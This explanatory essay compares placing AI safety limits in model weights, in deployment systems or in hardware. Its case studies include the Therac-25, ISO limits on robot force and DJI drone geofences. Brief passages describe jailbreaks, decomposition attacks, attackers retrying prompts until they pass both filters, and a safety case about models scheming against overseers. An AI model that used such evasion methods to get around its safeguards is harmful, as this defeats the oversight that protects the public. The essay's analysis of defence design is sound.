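# Where AI safety constraints should be located: in the trained model, in the hardware or in the surrounding system

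## Three places to put a constraint, and why the choice matters

An AI safety constraint is a limit on what an AI system does. For example, a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, a robot arm stops when it touches a person, and a drone will not take off beside a runway. Engineers can put such a limit in the trained model, in the software, people and contracts around the model, or in the hardware that the model runs on or controls. The choice makes little difference for most consumer uses, but it matters a great deal when someone with a lawful reason needs the system to do what the limit prevents. Armies, bomb-disposal units and network defenders regularly have such needs, which underlie the 2026 disputes between AI companies and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) over language models.

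A soldier preparing for a hostage rescue, a locksmith whose client has lost the keys to a strongroom, and a burglar trying to break into one all type the same sentence when they ask how to breach a fortified door.

The model receives only that sentence and any earlier conversation. This text doesn't distinguish the burglar from the soldier unless they describe themselves, and the burglar can claim to be a soldier. Identical input produces the same distribution of answers, so a model that refuses the burglar will also refuse the soldier.

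The software and staff around the model can have much more information than the model does, including the account, the contract behind it, the network that carried the request, and the account's other requests that week. A request from a closed army network is unlikely to come from a burglar, a locksmith can upload a licence, and an account that asked yesterday when a certain family goes on holiday deserves a closer look. But somebody has to collect this information and connect it to the decision, because a filter that reads only the text has no more information than the model did.

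The hardware has almost none of this information. A chip can store a count of its operations and perhaps evidence of its location, but neither is relevant to breaching a door. If a robot does the breaching, sensors on its cutting tool measure force, heat and position. A cap on cutting force will stop either everyone or no one, regardless of who owns the door or what anyone typed.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) places such questions in a grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and why. The paper's example is the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which is as useful to a bioterrorist as to a vaccine researcher. A system that judges grey-zone requests by content alone will refuse some people with good reasons (over-refusal) and help some people with bad ones.

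### The three locations

The trained model is the *learned policy*, which maps what it observes or reads to an action or an answer. A *trained constraint* is a limit on conduct that the developer, the company that trained the model, puts into its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The most common kind is a tendency to refuse requests for reasons of safety or policy. Developers usually produce it by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. They can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights, a technique called unlearning. Wybitul points out that unlearning takes the knowledge away from every user, and that many of its methods hide the knowledge without removing it. Safety training leaves the knowledge in place and makes its use depend on how legitimate the request appears, which depends on the user's own words.

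The *deployment system* is everything around the model that controls what reaches it and what its outputs can do. It includes monitors, permissions, staff, contract terms and classifiers, which are separate models that label inputs or outputs as allowed or not and may block them. Part of the system usually belongs to the developer and part to the *operator*, the organisation that deploys the model for its own purposes.

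A *hardware limit* is a physical or firmware restriction that applies regardless of what the model outputs, such as an interlock that cuts the power when a guard opens.

The boundaries between these places need care because people use the word "model" loosely. In *AI Safety* (2026), the system under scrutiny may be a bare model or an agent that already contains its own software harness and guardrails. That agent, together with the safeguards around it, may then become the system under scrutiny one level up. "In the model" therefore has to mean in the weights, or the phrase will cover nearly anything. Other schemes draw the boundaries differently. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models are capable of, divides training into control over the data and intervention on the weights, and adds guardrails after deployment as a further layer. It recommends combining these layers because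 each fails in its own way when used alone.

Hardware covers both the machine that a model moves and the chip that it runs on. Controls on chips govern where computing happens and how much of it, but hardly ever what the model does. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 proposed chip-level mechanisms by function and readiness. Cloud billing records are already used for monitoring, while counters that add up a chip's operations and halt it at a licensed total are still at the research stage. Location verification is closest to becoming law, through the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would make companies verify that advanced chips stay where their licences put them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, in which a server at a known place signals the chip, and the delay before the authenticated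 reply limits how far away the chip can be. Congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence act, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Location verification would reveal where a diverted chip is without disabling it, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill should not be read as requiring a kill switch. None of these controls could distinguish the soldier from the burglar. Inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computation, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts with the inspection of enriched uranium. The same work describes programmable chip add-ons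 that would block disallowed functions. Those would come nearer to governing conduct, but Ansari found no working prototypes of on-chip controls in the literature.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on the weights. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask a sensible safety question about a model until they have specified where and how it will run.

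Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive email to steal passwords or plant malicious software. In small tests, they confirmed that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person using public information. Such an email mentions an urgent project deadline and asks the recipient to click a link or open an attachment, as thousands of honest office emails do. The harmful part is the web page behind the link or the attached file, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. Because the model has only an ordinary email to go on, a developer could make it refuse phishing emails only by making it refuse emails in general, which would rule out marketing and a good deal of office work. The defences that do work, email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, operate where the link is visible.

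The argument is strong because the attack needs no jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's training. Even if the training works perfectly, the attack can still succeed, because the attacker decides how much context to give the model. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point to disinformation. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. They also prefer monitoring to refusal for models that a company hosts itself. An analyst reviewing an account may have hundreds of queries to read, and sometimes an actual attack to compare them with, whereas the model has to decide one query at a time.

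They think the claim applies mainly to misuse, and less strongly to accidents, bias and malicious text planted in a model's input. They also allow exceptions, chiefly sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They first listed non-consensual intimate imagery as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted consented. They added that refusing all nudes is still a worthwhile trade-off, and one that many developers make.

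Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024) argues in reply that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the context of deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. One can accept that inspecting a model's weights will never show whether a deployment is safe and still think that changing the weights will make many deployments safer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their correction about intimate imagery. As with phishing, the model lacks the fact that would settle whether a request is harmful, but they still endorse training it to refuse, because losing legitimate images matters less than losing legitimate emails would.

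So the disagreement comes down to a price, and it helps to write the price out. Let *p* be the share of requests of some kind that are harmful, *H* the harm that an answer does in those cases, and *B* the benefit of an answer in the others. If a refusal really prevents the harm, refusing every such request is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

For sexual images of children, *B* is zero, so refusing is always the better choice. For emails, *p* is tiny and *B* is respectable, so answering is better. For the fortified door, the choice depends on *p*, which varies with who is using the model. If one request in 100 comes from a burglar, refusing is better only when preventing one break-in outweighs 99 useful answers. In a regiment of military engineers, where the share might be one in 100,000, it has to outweigh 99,999. Both groups use the same model weights, so a threshold that suits the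 general public is badly wrong for the regiment, and O'Keefe's "sometimes" covers different cases for each operator.

A developer can train the model to respond to context, such as an operator's standing instruction that its users are bomb-disposal officers. This helps, but anyone who controls that channel can write the same instruction, so whether it can be trusted depends on who has access to the channel, which the deployment system controls. Wybitul grants that developers could in principle feed verified facts about the user into safety training, but he expects the result to be harder to inspect and modify than a check outside the model.

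Parts of the 2024 essay are out of date. It assumes a model that returns text to a person who does the rest. An agent that also builds the web page and sends the messages has the malicious part in its own working memory, so the argument from missing context is much weaker for agents. An attacker can respond by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces, as in the *decomposition attack* Wybitul describes. The essay also assumes that what a model can tell a would-be bioterrorist is readily available on the internet. Wybitul cites a 2025 study that found frontier models had more tacit knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists. That raises *H* and strengthens the case for putting refusals in the weights.

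Trained constraints do poorly even when the request contains the context the model needs. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests models on 430 tasks built from software vulnerabilities, each with three phases: security analysis, a proof of concept and a working exploit. It scores how much a response reduces the effort still needed for an attack. The difference between analysing a flaw and writing an exploit is visible in the request, whoever sends it. Yet current models, both open and closed, were not sensitive enough to the difference between low-risk and high-risk requests. Better training might fix this, though it could not fix the phishing problem.

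Moving the constraint outside the model has its own weaknesses. Operators want filters to be fast and cheap, so filters tend to be small models, which have less knowledge. In *SafePro* (2026), a safety test for agents that do professional work, two dedicated safeguard models recognised unsafe instructions much less accurately than large general models prompted to act as judges. This result reflects the models' ability rather than their location, since an operator could pay to run a large model as the outside judge. An outer layer that depends on people also works only as well as those people do. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) describes a hiring tool that met its technical standards but ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, in a firm with no meaningful oversight of it.

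A constraint outside the model can guarantee that a system produces only permitted outputs, which training cannot do. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an undated essay by an engineer, imagines a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however clever or hostile the model inside. The guarantee comes from restricting the system so tightly that it is nearly useless for anything else. A military planner's assistant has to produce free text, which no short list of permitted outputs can cover.

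### What a second layer buys

Developers mostly use several constraints at once, an approach known as defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors as increasingly common, but adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

Suppose a trained constraint misses 1% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones. A classifier behind it misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. Either layer can stop a request on its own. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

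| | Trained constraint alone | Classifier alone | Both, if errors are independent | Both, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests let through | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Good requests wrongly blocked | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 15% |

If the failures are independent, a harmful request gets through with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or five in 10,000. If they coincide, so that whatever fools the better layer also fools the weaker one, 100 in 10,000 get through and the classifier has added nothing. Most real pairs lie somewhere between. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between the failures, the joint rate is

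*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

A correlation of 0.1 sounds slight. It lifts the rate from 0.05% to about 0.27%, more than five times as many successful attacks.

The failures of a model and a text filter are likely to be correlated, because both judge mainly by what the user has typed, as Wybitul observes of current systems. A false story that gets past one has a fair chance of getting past the other. Attackers also keep trying different requests until one passes, so the requests that matter are the ones most likely to beat both layers. A layer can be nearly independent if it uses different information or a different mechanism, such as a database of credentials, a human reviewer with the case file, or a cap on motor torque that no wording can affect.

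Legitimate operators lose good requests under this arrangement, because each request has to pass both layers. If the layers' errors are independent, a good request passes with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so 14.5% of good requests fail. If the errors overlapped completely, the two layers would together block only 10%. For a bomb-disposal unit that sends 10,000 requests, ten of them improper, adding the classifier would block about 450 more good requests and stop, on average, less than a tenth of one further improper request. That is about 4,700 good answers lost for each bad one prevented. On a public service with many attackers, the same classifier might be well worth having.

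Real filters can wrongly refuse far fewer than 5% of requests. Wybitul gives a rate of about 0.5% for Constitutional Classifiers, a filter system from the AI company Anthropic. That figure is an average over general traffic, so it doesn't show where the refusals are concentrated. He also estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would add friction to only 0.85% of queries. Most people would be unaffected, but a virology laboratory would face these checks all day.

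### Five questions for each case

The cases that follow range from radiotherapy machines to fighter aircraft and language models, and they have little in common technically. To make them comparable, each one gets the same questions:

1. Who can change the constraint?
2. What information does it have when it acts?
3. Does it still hold when the model errs?
4. Can a legitimate operator have it relaxed?
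5. Can an outsider check it?

A constraint binds only those who cannot alter it, so its location matters. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, including the developer, can retrain the model. Whoever runs a filter can quickly edit it. Putting a constraint in hardware does not guarantee that it will be harder to alter. Ansari rates the operation counters already in Nvidia's H100 chips as the weakest basis for on-chip metering against a determined adversary, because their designers meant them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware.

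The fortified door and the phishing email raise the second question. A constraint that does well on that question often does worse on the third. A trained constraint shares its weights with the behaviour it is supposed to limit, so one failure of understanding can defeat both. An interlock, or software that checks a robot's proposed motion against a stated limit, works from a few measurements and does not depend on the model being right. But because it has so little information, it cannot make an exception for a rescue.

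On the fourth question, Wybitul's proposal shows what relaxation could look like. The provider sorts sensitive knowledge into categories with the help of domain experts and attaches a check to each. Moderate risks require proof of identity, which costs under $2 a user, and high risks require a biosafety certificate. A classifier then labels each output, and a user without the right credential gets a refusal or closer logging. If the provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users lose nothing and some gain. The scheme is still only a proposal. It ties real names to sensitive questions, and it could shut out researchers in countries that issue no such certificates. A constraint in the weights can't be relaxed this way, so the operator has to persuade the developer to train a different version or to teach the model to accept the operator's word.

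Constraints in all three places tend to be hard for outsiders to check. Outsiders can send a model test prompts, but no finite set of prompts covers everything that users will send. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) sets out a formal guarantee for the models in robots and vehicles, that the output meets a stated safety property for every input in a data set *D*, but this guarantee does not cover inputs outside *D*. Deployment systems can be harder still to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want most defences there, conceded in 2024 that they had no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it. For chips, Ansari thinks that a tamper-proof device is the wrong standard and proposes one that shows when someone has tampered with it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. Sometimes outsiders cannot even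 tell what they are reviewing. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, to show that its AI could not scheme against its overseers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the published argument did not make clear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails.

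## Hardware limits on dangerous machines: the Therac-25 and force-limited robot arms

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died from the effects. Its software, which one person wrote in assembly language over several years, involved no AI, but the case allows an unusually clear comparison between software and hardware limits. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults but also had separate protective circuits, and it injured no one.

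Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs them from lawsuits, correspondence and the files of the US and Canadian regulators.

### A machine with one beam and two uses

The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays, and it made both from the same electron beam. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, a beam about 100 times stronger struck a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed most of them. The magnets, target and filter sat on a rotating turntable. The turntable also had a third position, with a mirror that staff used with a lamp to line up the patient, and the beam had to stay off while it was there. The main danger was that the strong beam would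 come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French partner had built the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older machine that could run without one. They kept the older machine's mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored how the electron beam was spreading. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and chose not to duplicate all of this hardware. Instead, the software read three small switches on the turntable to determine whether the beam could come on. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

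### The editing fault and the counter fault

In March 1986 an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did after a stop. Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. A normal treatment is about 200 rads. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

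The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the fault, and found that it depended on typing speed. It was a *race condition*, an error that appears only when tasks running at the same time finish in an unlucky order:

1. Once the operator had entered a treatment mode, one routine looked up the matching beam settings and then spent about eight seconds setting the magnets.
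2. During those eight seconds it should have kept checking for corrections. It checked only while a certain flag was set, and a subroutine cleared that flag after its first run, with several magnets still to go.
3. A separate routine positioned the turntable, and this one did read the corrected mode.
4. An operator who made the correction and got back to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds therefore had a turntable set for electrons and a beam set for X-rays. No part of the program compared the two.

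The dose display was also wrong, because the measuring chambers could not handle such a concentrated beam and gave a low reading.

The second fault was discovered after an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, a routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. If the variable was not zero, another routine checked the turntable's position. The variable was one byte long and could hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, with the mirror still in the beam's path. AECL estimated that the patient received 4,000 to 5,000 rads from each of two attempts, though the total prescribed dose was 86 rads. AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value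 on each pass instead of adding one.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to find either fault. Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pointed out that the machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident.

### Why the Therac-20 only blew fuses

The University of Chicago used a Therac-20 to teach students. Whenever a new class began, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, the physicist there, experimented and found that certain ways of editing the prescription blew the fuses. The editing fault was the cause, but the protective circuits had kept the beam off each time.

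The same software fault killed patients on the Therac-25 but was only a nuisance on the Therac-20, which is strong evidence for hardware limits. However, this comparison covers only the editing fault, and Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any single cause. They also list AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries, its poor software practices and its unrealistic risk estimates. After the first Tyler overdose, AECL told the clinic that it knew of no other cases, although it had already investigated one in Hamilton, Ontario.

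Unlike better programming, an interlock can protect against faults its designer did not foresee. Programmers have to find a race condition before they can repair it, but a circuit that cuts the beam after one excessive pulse works even against faults nobody has found. The FDA reached this view in early 1987, when it admitted in an internal memo that it could not find every way the software might fail. The final plan for correcting the Therac-25, in July 1987, added a circuit of this kind, interlocks and an independent sensor for the turntable's position. Canadian regulators had asked for such a sensor in November 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

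The Therac-25 stopped itself in several of the accidents, but the operator could override the stop. Serious errors required a complete reset, while lesser ones caused a "treatment pause", after which the operator could resume by pressing a single key, up to five times. In Hamilton the operator restarted the machine four times because the display indicated that the patient had received no dose. A therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. People who see so many harmless stops learn to press the key, so a constraint that legitimate operators can override too easily may offer little protection. The final plan for correcting the machine required operators to re-enter the whole prescription after every dose-related stop.

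Hospitals also found the hardware easier to check than the software. AECL would not show them its source code and said the computer lacked the memory for an audit trail. But many physicists already tested the interlocks on new machines, and a Vancouver clinic had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, not of the software alone. Narayanan and Kapoor made almost the same claim about AI models 31 years later. Leveson and Turner were also worried about engineers replacing interlocks with software. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that engineers still often did this in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and that software often controlled the interlocks that remained.

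### How fast a robot may move beside a person

Switching off a radiation beam is nearly always safe, but a robot arm that works beside people has to keep moving and will eventually bump into someone, so the limit has to be on how hard it can hit them. The main rules come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, from the US automation trade association A3, gives the specification's central idea, which is that where a workplace allows contact, accidental contact must not cause pain or injury.

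The specification describes four ways for people and robots to share a space. Only one of them, *power and force limiting*, covers accidental contact between a person and a moving robot. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot installations, copied the specification's contact limits unchanged into an annex. The revision also dropped the idea of a "collaborative robot" that is safe by design. Only a complete application, including its tool and its task, can now count as collaborative.

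The force limits for robot arms rest largely on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they began to feel pain. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that a robot that reacts only after detecting contact is too late to do much about the first spike of force. The robot therefore has to be moving slowly enough before contact.

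To find that speed, Zanella and colleagues treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for the soft tissue. The robot moves towards a person who is standing still. At the moment of greatest compression the two move together, and the spring has taken up an energy of ½*μv*². A spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* holds *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

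*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*_human + 1/*m*_robot.

- *v* is the robot's speed relative to the body part just before contact, in metres per second.
- *F* is the largest force allowed on that body part, in newtons.
- *k* is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre.
- *m*_human is the mass of the body that effectively takes part in the collision, in kilograms.
- *m*_robot is the same for the robot. ISO's approximation is half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it carries.
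- *μ* is the reduced mass, which combines the two and is always smaller than either.

For the chest, the table that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce gives a force of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The 140 N applies to sustained pressure. For contacts shorter than half a second the specification allows at least twice as much, hence 280 N. Suppose the robot has 26 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg, which makes its effective mass 15 kg. Then 1/*μ* = 1/40 + 1/15, so *μ* is about 10.9 kg, and

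*v* = 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s.

That is less than half walking pace. The chest would compress by about 11 mm and absorb 1.6 joules. With an effective mass of 5 kg, the robot could move at 0.84 m/s, which is one reason manufacturers make these arms light.

The permitted speed also depends heavily on whether the person can move away. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped body part as having infinite mass, which makes *μ* equal to the robot's mass. The table applies this assumption and the limit for sustained force to the same 15 kg robot.

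| Contact | Force limit | Reduced mass | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 280 N | 10.9 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Chest, pinned against a wall | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand, free to move back | 280 N | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, pinned against a table | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s |

For a hand, the difference is a factor of ten. The pinned case is common because arms often work over tables. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculated speed limits of 0.13 and 0.16 m/s for two commercial arms in that situation.

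A speed cap in the robot's safety controller holds whatever a planner or a learned policy asks for. It is only as good as the numbers behind it, though. ISO's estimate of the robot's mass is often too cautious, but Zanella and colleagues show that in some arm positions the true effective mass is higher than the estimate, and then the formula permits too much speed. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, so that it may move faster under the same rule. In their simulations it did so while staying within the specification. Their method puts part of the safety back into software, because the arm is light only while the controller works. If the controller fails during a collision, the person is hit by the full mass. (Filters that check a learned policy's movements one at a time raise related questions, which belong with robots run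 by such policies.)

### The knife and the casualty

A kitchen knife weighs perhaps 0.2 kg. When the gripper picks one up, the robot's effective mass rises from 15 to 15.2 kg, and the speed the formula permits at the chest barely changes, falling from 0.536 to 0.534 m/s.

The area of contact has changed. Zanella and colleagues point out that the tabulated forces assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, and that the safe force is lower for a sharp tool. The point of a knife might touch one square millimetre, so the same 280 N would produce a hundred times the pressure. The robot would have to slow to about 5 mm per second to bring the pressure back down. Even that figure is of little use, because the model describes tissue that springs back, and a knife cuts it.

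The standards deal with this before the robot starts work. Sirris, a Belgian research centre for industry, advises that the risk assessment must cover the tool, the workpiece and the process, and that engineers should test every installation. This works well for a robot that spends years putting the same bolts in the same holes, but much less well for one that fetches whatever people ask for, because the assessment is out of date as soon as the robot picks up something it didn't cover, such as a knife. The robot would then need a camera and a model that recognises knives, and the limit would depend on the model being right.

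The opposite problem arises when a robot has a good reason to use a lot of force. The 140 N limit for sustained pressure on the chest is about the weight of 14 kg. Dragging an unconscious 80 kg person across a floor takes around 390 N if the friction is half the person's weight, so a rescue robot that pulled on a chest strap and respected the limit could not move them. Most people would accept a bruise to get out of a burning building, but the limit doesn't account for emergencies because it is based on the pain thresholds of the Mainz volunteers, who were not in danger.

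A bomb-disposal robot may need to force open a car door, but usually nobody is near it, so its force limit is much easier to relax. People can also be protected in other ways. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), lists light curtains and laser scanners as alternatives or additions to force limiting. Some researchers have combined these methods so that a robot moves quickly when people are far away and applies the force limits when someone comes close. The robot then needs reliable information about where people are, which a force cap alone does not require. This arrangement doesn't help a casualty, because a rescue robot has to touch the person it is rescuing.

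### Robots that fall over when the power goes off

Interlocks work only if the machine has a safe state to return to. The Therac-25 was safe with its beam off, and an arm bolted to the floor is usually safe when it stops moving. A two-legged robot stays upright only by continuously adjusting its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts its power may make it fall on someone nearby.

If a 70 kg humanoid robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 550 joules. Only part of that would go into a bystander, but one per cent would be more than three times the 1.6 joules in the chest calculation. It might be safer for the robot to kneel or sit down before stopping, but its motors, sensors and balance software would have to keep working during the emergency, when someone may have reason to distrust them.

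Existing standards mostly do not cover such machines. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, found in a report on humanoids that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable when standing still. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not apply in industry.

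ISO is now writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. The draft covers robots of any shape that need active control to stay balanced. By June 2026 ISO had sent a committee draft for consultation, which is still an early stage. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, said in February that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it in May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. She named falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards. A separate second part will cover how to install and use the robots.

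The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out. ISO 13482 covers homes, and ISO is revising it too. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that Jae-Seong Lee, a Korean technology policy researcher, criticized the proposed revision for covering hazards and risk assessment without setting limits or proposing test methods.

China is planning a broader set of humanoid robot standards. Its industry ministry began consulting on draft guidelines for a national system in August 2026 and wants the system in place by 2028, as Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026) reports. The proposed standards include test methods, capability grading and safety governance. The need is pressing because Chinese manufacturers made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global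 Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

The ISO draft will do little for bomb-disposal units. It excludes explosive environments and robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely, and it gives military robots as an example of machines that other standards may cover. An army can therefore buy a legged robot without the draft's limits and without asking anyone to relax them, but it also has no agreed test of whether soldiers can safely stand beside the robot. Governments have begun to control such robots by other means. Global Times reports that from 29 December 2026 exporters will need a licence to ship certain legged robots out of China. The commerce ministry's stated reason is that armed forces can use them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

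## No-fly limits built into civilian drones

Hobbyists, roof surveyors, fire brigades and armies all buy the same small drones, most of which come from one Chinese company, DJI. In 2013 DJI began building a limit into its drones to keep them away from airports and other sensitive places. It stopped enforcing that limit in the United States in January 2025, so a drone that would previously have been blocked from flying over the White House now only warns its pilot. US law had never required the limit, and DJI chose to remove it.

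### How the fence worked

Engineers call such a limit a *geofence*. The drone worked out its position from satellite signals and compared it with a stored map of forbidden areas. If the two conflicted, the drone's software overrode the person holding the controller, and it would have overridden an AI pilot in the same way. DJI sorted the areas into four kinds:

| Zone | What the drone did | How a user got permission |
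|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would not take off inside; stopped and hovered at the edge | Applied to DJI, whose staff reviewed each request |
| Altitude | Flew, but only up to a ceiling of 60 or 150 m | Applied to DJI for a higher ceiling |
| Authorization | Would not fly by default | Unlocked the zone with a verified DJI account |
| Enhanced warning | Displayed a warning | Pressed "Confirm" |

According to DJI's *Airport GEO Zones*, the restricted zone at an airport was a rectangle 1.2 km wide that ran 3 km past each end of the runway. For a 3 km runway, this closed about 11 square kilometres to drones, and height limits applied much further out. Other zones covered prisons, nuclear power plants and government buildings. DJI could also add temporary zones for large events and disasters.

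Unlike an interlock, a geofence needs accurate information from outside. Its map reached the drone through updates that the owner had to install. After a DJI drone crashed in the White House grounds in January 2015, the company quickly issued an update that stopped its drones from flying over Washington. Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015) reported that most owners would not have to install it, and that those who declined would only miss later features.

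### Permission that arrived late

A surveyor who wanted to inspect a roof near an airport needed permission from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and then from DJI. The FAA could approve the flight almost at once through an automated system called LAANC, but at DJI an employee had to read the application. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told Hollister in *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* that pilots could lose a job because the FAA's time slot ran out while they waited. He estimated that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace. DJI tried to answer within an hour, at any time of day.

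DJI had based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match the FAA's maps, so pilots could not be sure from the app where they were allowed to fly.

An hour's delay matters more to a search party than to a surveyor. Wayne Baker, who works with emergency services for DJI, told Hollister that police and fire agencies ran into blocked areas every week and sometimes every day. He gave the example of a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather. The blocks also tended to come at the worst times. DroneSense's *DJI Unlocking*, a software supplier's guidance for emergency services, warns that drones may lock during major events.

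DJI had tried to keep its no-fly limits from blocking emergency services by checking those services in advance. *QEP* (Singh, 2021) describes the company's Qualified Entities Program, which gave fire, police and rescue services an unlocking certificate valid for at least five years. An agency sent in a signed letter, its chief pilot's licence and the serial number of every drone. Approval took a few days in North America and up to ten working days in Europe. A Swedish police manager said the force's officers could fly without restrictions after it joined.

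This is close to the credential scheme that Wybitul proposes for sensitive questions to language models, but DJI put it into practice. It gave the drone information about its operator as well as its position and a map. Its weakness was that each certificate was tied to a particular account, drone and country. A repair could change a drone's serial number, which meant more paperwork. Baker said that pilots still had trouble when they changed logins or went to another area. Welsh had often heard from firefighters and other responders who went into a disaster area to help a neighbouring agency and spent minutes or hours getting a drone unlocked.

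It is uncertain how much harm the delays did. Most of this testimony comes through DJI, which was defending its decision to remove the fence. Welsh and Baker could not name a case where someone had died or been injured because an unlock came too late. Baker said it was reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances. That is plausible given how often the agencies ran into blocks, but it is not a measurement. DJI would not give details of individual unlocks, citing privacy.

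### From fence to warning

On 13 January 2025 the restricted zones on DJI's US maps became enhanced warning zones. DJI (2025) replaced its own map with the FAA's and left pilots to decide whether to fly there. To get the change, owners had to connect the app to the internet and press "Update", so they could decline it, just as most of them could decline the Washington update ten years earlier.

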